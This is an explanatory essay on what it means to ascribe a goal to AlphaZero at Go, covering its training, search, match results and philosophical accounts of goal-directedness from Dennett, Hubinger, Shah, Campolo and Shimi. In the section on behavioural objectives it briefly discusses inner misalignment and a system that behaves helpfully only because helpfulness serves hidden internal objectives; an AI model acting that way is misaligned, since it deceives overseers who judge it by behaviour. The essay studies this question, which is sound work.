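# Behavioural objectives in AI: what it means to say that AlphaZero's goal is to win at Go

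## AlphaZero, Go and the terms needed to discuss its goals

AlphaZero is a computer program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. It plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no records of human play, and it reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. People often say that its goal at Go is to win. This could be a claim about the quantity that training minimised, a pattern in AlphaZero's moves, or something inside the program that steers its choice of moves, and these need not agree. A system's behavioural objective is the goal it appears to pursue, judging from its behaviour alone, and AlphaZero at Go is the standard example. Discussing this example precisely requires knowing how Go decides a winner and how the program receives that result.

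### How Go decides a winner

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and Black starts. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty intersection. When the opponent fills the last one, the group comes off. A player may pass, the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese rules, each side's score is the number of its stones on the board plus the empty points that they alone surround. White also receives compensation points (komi) because moving first is an advantage. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, sets komi at 7.5, and the half point rules out a draw. If Black finishes with 184 points and White with 177, komi raises White's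 score to 184.5, and White wins by half a point. If the count were 159 to 202, White would win by 50.5 points, but the two wins would count equally.

### How AlphaZero picks a move

AlphaZero has two working parts, a neural network and a tree search. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, with almost the same settings throughout, and only the Go copy matters for the sentence about winning at Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as

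(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position and θ stands for the network's weights, the many adjustable numbers that training changes. In Go the input s consists of 17 grids of 19 × 19. Sixteen of them hold the two players' stones in the current position and the seven before it, because the ban on repetition makes some moves illegal that look legal on the present board. The last grid gives the colour to move, which matters because White has the komi. The first output, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing. The second, v, is a single number between −1 and 1 that estimates the expected result z of the game for the player to move, with z = −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

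The search (Monte Carlo tree search, in the trade's name for it) improves on the network's first guess by playing out continuations. It builds a tree of positions, and for every move a from a position s in that tree it stores three numbers: the visit count N(s,a), the network's prior probability P(s,a), and Q(s,a), the average of the estimates found beyond that move. A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

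Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the sum runs over all moves b available in s and the constant c sets the amount of exploration. (AlphaZero took this rule over from AlphaGo Zero.) The second term is large for moves that the network rates as likely and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate, so that in the long run Q decides. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the program runs the network on it once, keeps p as the priors for the next moves, and averages v into the Q of every move on the path. If the simulation reaches a finished game, the rules of Go supply the result and the network's estimate plays no part.

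AlphaZero ran 800 such simulations for each move in training. The search probabilities π are each move's share of the visits at the root, so a move that received 600 of the 800 visits has π = 0.75. In matches, the program plays the most visited move.

### One game of self-play

A training game begins with an empty board and Black to move. The program runs its simulations, adding random noise to the root priors so that unlikely moves get tried, and obtains π₁. It draws the move at random in proportion to π₁, which keeps the games varied, and stores the pair (s₁, π₁). Then it presents the board from White's side and searches again with the same network, which plays both colours until the game ends.

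When both sides have passed, or the game has run past a length limit, the program scores the final position by the Tromp–Taylor rules, a formal version of area counting that gives a definite result even where the players have left boundaries unsettled. If the count is the 184 to 177 above, White has won by half a point, and the program attaches z = +1 to every stored position in which White was to move and z = −1 to every position in which Black was. A White win by 50.5 points would have produced the same labels, and no later stage of training recovers the margin. Silver and colleagues show one such half-point win for White, in a game AlphaGo Zero played against itself after 70 hours of training.

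The stored triples (s, π, z) join those from other games. Training draws a batch of 4,096 positions and changes the weights a little in whatever direction reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here (z − v)² is the squared error of the network's forecast. If the network gave v = 0.2 with White to move, White's win makes this term 0.64, and a loss would have made it 1.44. π·log p is the sum, over all moves, of the search probability times the logarithm of the network's probability. With the minus sign in front, the term is smallest when p equals π, so minimising it moves the network's probabilities towards those produced by the 800-simulation search. In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of the weights and c is a small constant (10⁻⁴ in AlphaGo Zero, and unrelated to the c in the search rule). This term is included to keep the weights from growing and the network from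 fitting its data too closely. The next games of self-play use the new weights. For the Go results in the 2017 preprint, DeepMind repeated the update 700,000 times and generated 21 million games.

It is easy to miss that the loss pays nothing for winning. A position from a lost game, with a confident v = −1, contributes zero to the first term, exactly as a correctly forecast win does. Winning comes in through the search, which favours moves with a high Q, and Q is an average of forecast results. The network learns to reproduce the choices of that search and to forecast how they turn out. (Whether the search therefore contains a goal is a further question about the program's insides.)

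There is some experimental evidence that a low loss does not guarantee strong play. In *Searching by learning*, Wang (2021) trained small AlphaZero-like programs on 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, a game of making four in a row. Some runs minimised only the forecast term, some only the move term, and others the sum or product of the two. The best choice varied with the game and was usually not the sum, though Wang considers the sum a fair default. In 5 × 5 Connect Four, the players' ratings fell during training even as the loss fell. Those ratings come from each run's own games, and Wang warns against comparing them between runs, but the trend within a run is still some evidence of how play changed. So "AlphaZero's goal is to win" cannot be just another way of stating the loss.

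### Match results

The published matches set AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero against earlier Go programs from DeepMind. The first of these, AlphaGo Lee, beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Plaat (2026) writes in *Learning to Play* that experts had expected such a result to be at least ten years away. AlphaGo Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games. There are two sets of figures for AlphaZero, one from the preprint and one from the final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018), which reports a new training run and longer games.

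| Match in Go | Thinking time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days of training) v. AlphaGo Lee | 2 hours each, plus overtime | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days of training) v. AlphaGo Master | 2 hours each, plus overtime | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero v. AlphaGo Zero (3 days), preprint | 1 minute a move | 60–40 |
| AlphaZero v. AlphaGo Zero (700,000 updates), final paper | 3 hours each, plus 15 seconds a move | AlphaZero won 61% |

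In both of its matches, AlphaZero played the version of AlphaGo Zero with the shorter training. Neither paper reports a match against the 40-day version, so the results do not show that AlphaZero was the best Go player of its time. Silver and colleagues drew a more modest conclusion from the 61% win rate, that a general method had matched one that exploited the symmetry of the Go board to get eight times as much data from each position.

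These systems date from 2017 and 2018. The strongest Go program now is KataGo, an open-source engine that also learns by self-play. The Korea Times called it the strongest in *Humans strike back* (2026), when the top-ranked human, Shin Jin-seo, used a two-stone head start to beat it 2–1 in July 2026. KataGo's training page shows that volunteers are still producing games for new networks.

### Policy, reward, return, optimality and game value

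Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. It has a vocabulary for stating goals exactly, which Plaat uses as the common language for planning and learning in games. Discussing AlphaZero's goals requires five terms from this vocabulary.

A *policy* is a rule that gives a system's action in each situation, or a probability for each available action. In Go it gives a move for every position. AlphaZero strictly contains two policies, the network's raw p and the choice that comes out of the search, and they differ enormously in strength. Silver and colleagues measured the gap for AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network alone, playing its most probable move, rated 3,055; with five seconds of search per move the program rated 5,185. Claims about how AlphaZero plays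 are claims about the whole program with its search running. (Textbooks usually write π for any policy. The AlphaZero papers keep that letter for the search probabilities.)

A *reward function* expresses a goal by giving a number to each state or action. The reward function for winning at Go gives 0 for every move until the game is over, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Another function could give the final margin instead, such as +0.5 for the narrow game above and +50.5 for the wide one. Both are valid reward functions for Go, and a player can be good at one and mediocre at the other.

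The *return* is the total reward over a whole game: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. The *expected return* is the average of this total over whatever is random in the play of both sides. With the win–loss reward and γ = 1, everything but the last reward is zero, so the return is just z, and

expected return = P(win) − P(loss) = 2 · P(win) − 1

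A player that wins 60 games in 100 has an average return of 0.2. The papers describe AlphaGo Zero as optimising the probability of winning and AlphaZero as optimising the expected outcome. The equation shows that these two objectives rank all policies identically in Go with a komi of 7.5, although they can differ in chess because chess has draws.

An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats in expected return on a given reward function. In a two-player game, which policies are optimal depends on the opponent. Against a player who always passes, placing one stone and then passing is optimal, because the whole board then counts as yours. The same policy would lose to any ordinary opponent.

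To remove this dependence, game theory supposes that both sides play as well as possible. The *game-theoretic value* V*(s) of a position is the result that the player to move can then secure. At the end of the game V* is simply z. For any earlier position,

V*(s) = max over legal moves of −V*(s′)

where s′ is the position after the move, and the minus sign is there because s′ belongs to the opponent. Go has no dice and no hidden cards, and the ban on repetition makes every game finite, so with a komi of 7.5 each position, taken with its history, has a value of exactly +1 or −1. Nobody knows which it is for the empty 19 × 19 board. The KataGo project's published opening books may be close to optimal play on 7 × 7, and on 9 × 9 the analysis is already much harder.

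Unlike V*, AlphaZero's v estimates the average result of AlphaZero's self-play from a position, mistakes included, so it can sensibly be 0.2, a value V* can never take. The preprint's match also shows that AlphaZero fell short of optimal play in the game-theoretic sense. One colour has a forced win from the empty board, so an optimal player would win every game with that colour, but AlphaZero lost 19 of its 50 games as White and 21 of its 50 as Black.

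## What a behavioural objective is

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term *behavioural objective* in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Informally, it is the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. More technically, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover. IRL starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would account for it. Given AlphaZero's games, perfect IRL should return something close to the win–loss reward.

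The glossary that Hubinger and colleagues published for the paper calls the IRL version the formal one. It is not fully formal, because "perfect" does not specify which mistakes the method should expect of a player or how it should choose between reward functions that fit equally well. The glossary also mentions only what an *optimiser* appears to optimise, meaning a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents. The paper itself allows that arguably any system has a behavioural objective. This broader reading is more useful here, because it lets an observer ask about a system's objective before knowing how the system works inside.

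### Four objectives for one Go program

| Objective | Meaning | AlphaZero at Go |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the designers wanted the system to do | Play Go as strongly as possible |
| Base objective | The score or loss that training used to select the system | A low loss: accurate forecasts of results, move probabilities close to the search's, small weights |
| Internal objective | A goal represented inside the system and used to choose its actions | A high average forecast, Q, which the search favours |
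| Behavioural objective | The goal the system appears to pursue, judged from its behaviour | Winning the game |

In everyday speech all four are called "winning", and Go makes them unusually easy to confuse. The rules determine who has won, so DeepMind could train AlphaZero on the very result it cared about, and the forecasts, the search and the match scores all use that same result. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that real-world tasks, by contrast, rarely come with a reward function, and that the standard scores for machine translation or generated images are poor proxies that give degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

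Hubinger and colleagues remark that the base objective in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return, which is a fair description of AlphaZero's self-play as a whole. But each update lowers a loss that does not reward winning, and the program never computes this loss during a match. More generally, Hubinger and colleagues point out that a finished system's actions depend on its own workings and no longer on the base objective, although a system that training selected for a good score will tend to keep scoring well in similar conditions.

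DeepMind wrote the table's internal objective into the search by hand. Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned with objectives that nobody wrote. Training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. *Outer alignment* is the problem of matching the base objective to the intended goal, and *inner alignment* is the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. They also use Leike and colleagues' term *reward–result gap* for the difference between the base objective and the behavioural objective.

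Their example of such a gap is a maze. Designers reward a program for reaching a door, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn exactly the same reward. Now put the program in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may go to the blue door, or it may go just as reliably to the red objects, in which case its behavioural objective was never the base objective, though nothing in training could have revealed this. (It may also simply get lost.)

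The gap between behavioural and internal objectives is harder to see, because a system can behave well for the sake of something else. *Good behaviour* then supports a behavioural objective without settling the internal one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) contains the warning that behavioural success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, since a system with misaligned internal objectives may be helpful only because helpfulness is useful to it. (Whether internal structure should matter to talk of goals at all is a matter of dispute.)

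### What an observer can predict

Long before AlphaZero, Dennett (1971) described in *Intentional Systems* how attributing goals can help predict behaviour. His example is a person playing against a chess computer who wants to know its next move. The player could take the *physical stance* and trace the electrical events in the machine through to the printed reply. They could take the *design stance* and follow the program's instructions, trusting that every part works as designed. Or they could take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the machine has certain goals and information, working out the most rational move given these, and expecting that move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for the first two methods, so a human's best hope of beating one was to use the intentional stance.

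Dennett did not claim that the computer really has desires. One can call what one ascribes to it desires or "goal-specifications", and the predictions are the same. The choice of stance is pragmatic, and a person can switch between stances, taking the intentional stance as an opponent and the physical stance as a repairman. For Dennett, something is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's attempt to explain and predict it. A behavioural objective is the goal part of such an ascription, and ascribing one likewise does not imply that the system really has desires.

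Dennett admits that these predictions are precarious. They can fail because the observer is wrong about the machine's goals or information, because no single move is best, because the design has a flaw, or because the observer is worse than the machine at finding the best move. The last is the normal situation with AlphaZero, since nearly everyone who watches it is a far weaker player. The same was true of its predecessors. Leike and colleagues cite AlphaGo's Move 37 as one that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An observer who reasoned that AlphaGo wanted to win and would therefore play the best move would still have predicted the wrong move.

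The observer can still predict the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) illustrates this with the chess champion Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky cannot tell their levels of skill apart by looking at their moves. If he had to guess either man's next move, he could only name the one that seems best to him, so in any given position he would give the same answer for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change his forecasts of single moves, but it raises the probability he gives to the class of final positions in which Kasparov has won. Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, where he cannot predict a single turn but is confident that the car will end up at the airport.

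The forecast works only if the friend wants to reach the airport, plans competently and knows the city. Similarly, someone who knew only that AlphaZero's goal is to win at Go could not have forecast even the winner of its match with AlphaGo Zero, which had the same apparent goal. Against a beginner, AlphaZero's goal and skill together make the result nearly certain. So an observer can infer from the goal which result AlphaZero's play will favour, but needs an estimate of its skill to judge how strongly.

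The objective also lets an observer make forecasts in the middle of a game. Suppose AlphaZero has Black, and White's last stone leaves a group of 12 black stones with one empty neighbouring point, so that White can capture it next turn. The observer cannot tell whether AlphaZero will extend the group, capture some of the attacking stones or give the group up for something larger elsewhere. But if losing the group would lose the game, the observer can expect a reply that deals with the threat, even in a position that has never occurred before. The forecast changes if Black is 40 points ahead. Losing the group would take 12 points from Black and give White 12, reducing the lead by 24. Black would still win by 16, so a player whose goal is just to win has no need to answer the threat.

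One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a pinball's path is also hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole, and asked whether gravity then has a goal. Other readers replied that the odds at each bounce are enough to predict where the pinball ends up, whereas forecasting Kasparov's games also requires knowing that he is trying to win. If the hole is raised or blocked, the ball comes to rest somewhere else. Similarly, water never flows uphill a little so that it can flow down a lot later, whereas a Go player will give up stones to win a game.

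Another reader gave the example of a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, one can predict the room's temperature for months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader suggested that a consistent result produced by varying actions reveals a control system inside a black box. By this standard the thermostat has a behavioural objective, though a very simple one, and the same pattern gives a rough test for the harder cases below.

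### Objectives that fit anything

If any system can have a behavioural objective, so can a bottle cap, an example Hubinger and colleagues develop. A person searched through possible tools to find one that keeps water in a bottle, so optimisation produced the cap, but the cap itself runs no search. One could still describe it as behaving as if its objective were to keep the water in. But if someone pierces the bottle just below the cap, the water runs out and the cap stays where it is, which is a problem for this description.

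One objective that fits everything the bottle cap does, including leaking, assigns 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. The cap's objective is then to behave like a bottle cap, which it does optimally in every situation. As Hubinger and colleagues say, knowing this is neither interesting nor useful.

The same trick works for any policy. Take a Go player and let μ(h) be the move it makes after the history h, meaning all the moves so far. Define a reward function that depends on the history and on the player's next move a:

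R(h, a) = 1 if a = μ(h) and the player has followed μ up to now; otherwise 0

A player that follows μ earns 1 on every turn. One that departs from μ on its 50th turn has earned 49 by then and earns nothing afterwards, while following μ would have brought at least 50. So no policy beats μ, and μ is optimal for R. The condition about earlier moves closes a loophole. Without it, if following μ led to a game of 120 turns, a player might make one deviant move that stretched the game to 150 turns and earn 149 instead of 120. (For a policy that chooses at random, R can pay 1 for any move that the policy might make.)

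The argument applies however badly μ plays, even if it passes on every turn or loses every game. It also applies to AlphaZero, which is a problem for the view that the right objective is the one at which a system does best. On that view, "play as AlphaZero plays" would be a better objective for AlphaZero than "win at Go", because AlphaZero always achieves the first but sometimes loses.

Hubinger and colleagues refer to Leike and colleagues for the formal construction, which the earlier paper used more optimistically. If there is at least one history in which a system behaves as its users would wish, then there is a reward function whose optimal policies stay within the set of such histories, so a "correct" reward function for the task exists in principle. This is reassuring to a designer, but it is a problem for an observer who wants to learn something from a reward function, because some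 reward function exists for any behaviour at all.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to a common argument that highly capable AI systems will pursue goals. The argument is that such a system will avoid choices that others could exploit, so it will act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), and so it will pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's reply. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function does not show that a system is goal-directed. The comment calls this reasoning sound but says it misses an important connection between coherent choice and goals. Grace (2021), who also replied to Shah, illustrates his first premise with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature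 maximises a utility function that returns 1 for whatever it does.

An objective can also be empty because nothing the system does affects whether it is achieved. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give several such cases in their criticism of an attempt to measure goal-directedness. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none, so wandering at random is as optimal as anything else. In another, a stone "craves" cheese but cannot move, so it too does as well as it can. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. The Go equivalent would be the objective that the board should have 361 intersections, which AlphaZero and its opponent both achieve in every game.

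Winning at Go is different from both sorts of empty objective. It is defined without reference to AlphaZero's moves, and most ways of playing would fail to achieve it. It is difficult to turn this difference into a general rule.

### Two players of tic-tac-toe

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah proposes that a goal should let us predict what a system does in new circumstances. He imagines two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the position and the rules and applies minimax, working backwards from the possible endings and assuming that both sides play their best. The other looks up its move in a table that lists, for every position, the move minimax would choose. Nobody could tell the two apart by playing against them.

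If the rules are reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player calculates with the new rule and still plays perfectly. The table still lists the old moves, so when it has two in a row and the third square is free, it fills that square and loses. The minimax player looks to Shah as though it is trying to win, and the table does not.

This requirement lets an observer refute the attribution. It also rules out the claim that a bottle cap has the goal of keeping water in, because piercing the bottle creates a new circumstance in which the prediction fails. The tic-tac-toe case is less clear than it looks, because Shah's minimax player receives the new rule and the table does not. A person who had not heard about the change would also fill the third square, and nobody would conclude that they did not want to win. Dennett's version of the stance allows for this because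 he makes every prediction relative to the information the system has. The better objection to the table is that it has no way to take in the new rule, so it would play the same moves even if the rule were supplied.

AlphaZero would probably do badly at this test, at least at first. If someone reversed the scoring in the copy of the rules that its search uses, without retraining the network, the search would adapt near the end of a game, because many simulations would reach a finished position and get the reversed result from the rules. In the opening, hardly any simulations get that far. The search would rely on the network's forecasts, which still rate positions by the old rule, and would build up the kind of position that now loses. So AlphaZero would resemble the table early in the game and the minimax player late in it. Saying that "its goal is to win at Go" still yields good predictions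 for openings and opponents that AlphaZero has never met, so the claim is not empty. But it needs a range, such as winning at Go under the rules and komi of its training. Without one, it is unclear which failures would count against the claim.

Shah concedes a more serious gap. The goal "do whatever the table lists" also predicts without error what the table player does in new circumstances, including under reversed rules. Shah wants to count something like human well-being as a goal and to exclude "follow this particular policy", but says that he does not know how to draw the line in theory. He objects that goals of the excluded kind are weird and complicated, which suggests measuring how complicated they are.

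### Goals as short descriptions

Campolo's *Goals and short descriptions* (2020) takes up this suggestion. A fixed policy for n situations is a list of n actions. Its *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the list. Campolo proposes that a policy is directed at a goal if naming the goal describes the policy in far less space than listing its actions.

Take a maze with 100 squares and four possible moves on each. Writing down one move takes two bits, so the whole policy takes 200. Most policies cannot do much better. There are 2²⁰⁰ of them and fewer than 2¹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 190 bits, so fewer than one policy in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. But suppose the policy is the one that a learning method produces from a simple reward function: a small penalty on every square and a reward of 1 at the exit. Then it is enough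 to specify the method and the reward. If D is the data describing the maze, p a procedure that reads D and returns the reward function, and RL an ideal learning method that finds the best policy for it, then

K(μ | D) ≤ length(RL) + length(p) + a constant

where K(μ | D) is the complexity of the policy μ for someone who already has D. The procedure p only has to recognise the exit. In a maze of 10,000 squares the list of moves grows to 20,000 bits, while the right-hand side stays the same. A reward function with a different arbitrary number for every square would save nothing, since it would be about as long as the list.

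The proposal handles the general construction because the reward function R above contains μ. As a goal, R is therefore at least as long as the policy it is meant to describe, unless μ has some other short description. "Win at Go" does well under the proposal because the rules that decide the winner fit on a page, while the board has 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², possible arrangements (not all of them legal), since each of its 361 points can be empty, black or white.

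One complication is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Campolo replies that one can fix a language and that the core of the analysis does not change. This seems right for large environments, where a constant difference is negligible, but doubtful for one as small as tic-tac-toe. In the comments, a reader raised a case closer to AlphaZero, with made-up figures. A chess program has a network that takes a billion bytes to write down, the code that trained it takes 50,000, and the code that recognises checkmate takes 100. On Campolo's measure, the program's complexity should be about 50,000 bytes, as the reader later saw, because a short program can run the entire training before it plays, and the measure does not count running time.

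The goal plus an ideal learning method describes a perfect player, which AlphaZero is not. To derive AlphaZero's actual moves from "win at Go", one would have to add its mistakes or a short rule that generates them. Campolo allows for a similar rule in *quantilizers*, agents that choose at random from the top portion of a ranking instead of always taking the best option. Their description is hardly longer than that of an ideal optimiser with the same ranking, and Campolo regards them as pursuing more or less the same goal less hard.

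The most damaging objection concerns an agent that takes action A whatever happens. Nothing could have a shorter description, yet few people would say that it pursues a goal. Campolo agreed, writing that one may interpret A as the agent's goal, but the agent does nothing to ensure that it can still do A if something goes wrong. He considered excluding goals that concern only an agent's own output, though he did not want to insist that every goal must be about the world.

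In Go, this agent would be a player who always passes. Shah's requirement does not exclude it either, because "it will pass" is a correct prediction for every new position. So a description can be brief and hold in new circumstances without identifying a goal. The passing player has no result that stays the same while its actions change to secure it, which is the feature the reader with the thermostat pointed to. An observer can look for this feature without inspecting the program. If AlphaZero is forbidden to play the move it has chosen in a comfortable position, it will normally find another that also wins. But if the passing player is forbidden to pass, the observer can't use "always pass" to predict what it will do next.

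## Having a goal and being optimal at it

AlphaZero's policy *aims at* winning if winning is the goal that best predicts its play, in new positions as well as old ones, once the observer allows for its skill and for what it knows. The policy is *optimal* at winning only if no possible policy does better, so finding one better policy is enough to refute a claim of optimality. A player can aim at winning and still lose most games. AlphaZero lost 40 of its 100 games against AlphaGo Zero in the preprint's match, but those losses are no reason to think that it had a goal other than winning in those games.

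### What "no policy does better" means for two players

How well a policy does depends on whom it plays, so the claim of optimality needs splitting. Write J(μ, σ) for the expected return of a policy μ against an opponent's policy σ, and V for the game-theoretic value of the starting position to μ's side. Then

μ is *minimax-optimal* if J(μ, σ) ≥ V for every σ

μ is a *best response* to σ if J(μ, σ) ≥ J(μ′, σ) for every μ′

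A minimax-optimal player never averages less than the value of the game, whoever the opponent is. A best response scores as high an average as possible against one particular opponent, but may do terribly against others.

The best move can differ between the two standards. Suppose a chess position is a draw with perfect play, so V = 0, and the player must choose between a quiet move and a trap. The quiet move draws against anyone. The trap wins unless the opponent finds the one good reply, and loses if the opponent does. If this opponent finds the reply one time in ten, the trap has an expected return of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the quiet move has 0, so the best response is to set the trap. A minimax-optimal player would not set it, because a perfect opponent always finds the reply.

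In Go with a komi of 7.5, which has no draws, the minimax and best-response standards differ in another way. A minimax-optimal player with the winning colour wins every game, so its policy is also a best response to every opponent. With the losing colour, V = −1, the lowest possible result, so every policy is minimax-optimal, including passing on every turn. The minimax standard then doesn't distinguish between moves, while the best-response standard still favours moves that the particular opponent is likely to answer wrongly. A player who gives a beginner nine handicap stones surely starts from a lost position, but may still win by playing such moves.

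### AlphaGo against AlphaZero

Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, uses two of DeepMind's programs to argue that a system can have a goal without being good at achieving it. Shimi agrees with Dennett that attributing a goal to a system is a way of predicting what it will do, but disputes the further claim, made by some people, that it means predicting that the system will succeed.

1. If having a goal means that a system will predictably achieve it, then a system that predictably fails does not have the goal.
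2. AlphaGo would consistently lose to AlphaZero.
3. AlphaGo is still directed at winning when it plays AlphaZero.
4. So having a goal does not mean that a system will predictably achieve it.

The argument is valid, and it depends mostly on premise 3. Shimi supports this premise by intuition, since a bad Go player usually loses but does not seem any less directed at winning than a strong one. A firmer reason is that AlphaGo's policy chooses a move for each position, and a new opponent changes which positions AlphaGo meets and how its games end, but not the policy. Anyone who rejects premise 3 has to hold that AlphaGo had the goal of winning in Seoul, would stop having it when it played AlphaZero, and would regain it against the next human opponent, all without any change to the program. If we used the word "goal" that way, it would mean little more than the result a system happens to get.

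A defender of the success view who says that the goal predicts a win only against weaker players would concede Shimi's point, because that prediction depends on an estimate of skill as well as the goal.

Premise 2 is less well documented than it sounds. DeepMind's two AlphaZero papers report no match against AlphaGo Lee, the version that played in Seoul. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues say that AlphaZero's rating, based on games at one second a move, passed AlphaGo Lee's after eight hours of training, or 165,000 of its 700,000 updates. AlphaGo Lee is also unlikely to win many games against AlphaZero because it lost 100–0 to AlphaGo Zero, which lost to AlphaZero. The premise is more doubtful for AlphaGo Master, which had about 100 times those eight hours of training and has no published result against AlphaZero.

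However, the argument works without the doubtful cases. If we replace AlphaZero with AlphaGo Zero, its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee establishes premise 2, and AlphaGo Lee was surely trying to win all 100 games in whatever sense it had tried to win in Seoul.

### Optimal without the goal

Conversely, a policy can be optimal for a goal without aiming at it. Shimi describes a goal as a set of states and points out that the set could contain every state. Every policy achieves such a goal in every game, just as every policy achieves the objective that the board should have 361 intersections. Every policy is therefore optimal for it, and a player who moves at random is as good at achieving it as AlphaZero.

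A policy can be optimal at winning without aiming to win, so the problem is not limited to trivial goals. Always passing is a best response to an opponent who resigns on the first turn, and it is minimax-optimal from any lost position, yet a policy that always passes very clearly does not aim to win. A reader of Shimi's post gives an example with a nontrivial goal. A system that fetches somebody bananas whenever they want some perfectly achieves the goal "fetch bananas or beat this person at chess", though chess has no influence on anything it does. Its perfect record on that goal gives no reason to expect it to play decent chess once the bananas run out.

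An optimal record is evidence of an aim only to the extent that policies without the aim would have done worse. AlphaZero's record at Go is good evidence because a player without the aim would have lost nearly all of those games.

### How badly a player can play

Shimi allows that having a goal may require some minimum competence, since somebody can play so badly that it becomes debatable whether they are trying to win. One commenter on the post suspects that the problem is knowledge rather than competence. If a player cannot learn the rules, assuming that it wants to win doesn't help us predict anything except that it will keep playing. The commenter's example is AlphaZero "just starting out" at chess, when an onlooker might ask what it is trying to do.

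AlphaZero begins training at Go with random weights, so its forecasts and move probabilities carry no information, and its moves are effectively random until the search can reach finished games. But suppose that the opponent has just passed and AlphaZero is ahead on the board. If one simulation tries a pass, the game ends there, the rules give a result of +1, and most of the later simulations will go to the same move. So the untrained program may take a win that is one move away, even though it plays almost the whole game effectively at random.

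A more promising minimum requirement than a win rate is that the player's moves depend on what wins, at least in some range of positions, so that an observer who knows the goal can predict them better than one who doesn't. Untrained AlphaZero meets this requirement only at the very end of a game. A person in their first week of Go may lose to everyone, but if they rescue a large group whenever they notice it is in danger, they meet the requirement in far more positions. A player who moves at random never meets it, despite winning half its games against another random player.

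Very weak play can also suggest the wrong goal rather than no goal. A beginner might capture stones at every opportunity, even when another move would win the game. The goal of capturing stones would predict this beginner's moves better than the goal of winning, although the beginner may be trying to win and believe that capturing is the way to do it. The commenter proposes showing the player a better way to win and seeing whether they use it. This test works well with people but, as the commenter admits, may not work with programs. A finished Go program cannot take advice, but one can give it more time to search, and the moves it then chooses are some evidence of its goal.

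### Superhuman programs checked against perfect play

Nobody can say whether AlphaZero's opening moves are right or wrong, because nobody knows the values of the positions they lead to. For chess endings with only a handful of pieces, a computer can work backwards from the finished positions, recording the value of every position and the moves that preserve it. Plaat calls this retrograde analysis and notes that the correct moves it finds are sometimes highly artificial and counter-intuitive. The resulting *tablebases* now cover positions with up to seven pieces, including both kings. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts tablebases with chess engines, which play strong moves in any position but with no guarantee that the moves are right. A tablebase plays perfectly by looking up the answer, but only in the positions it covers.

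Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that copies AlphaZero's design and had overtaken AlphaZero's published strength at chess by 2020. They took every distinct legal position in nine types of ending with three or four pieces, leaving out those in which no move could affect the result. They then counted the mistakes, meaning moves that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, made by a strong network and by a weak one that had been updated only 60 times since random play. Their total counts for the six four-piece endings, which contain 20.6 million positions, are as follows.

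| | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations a move |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With three pieces on the board, Leela made no mistakes when it used the strong network and 400 simulations. With four, it played suboptimally in about one in 29,000 positions. In one of the positions it misplayed, moving the king to either of two squares wins, but Leela chose a third square, which leads to a draw. The network's forecast for the drawing move was too high, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct it.

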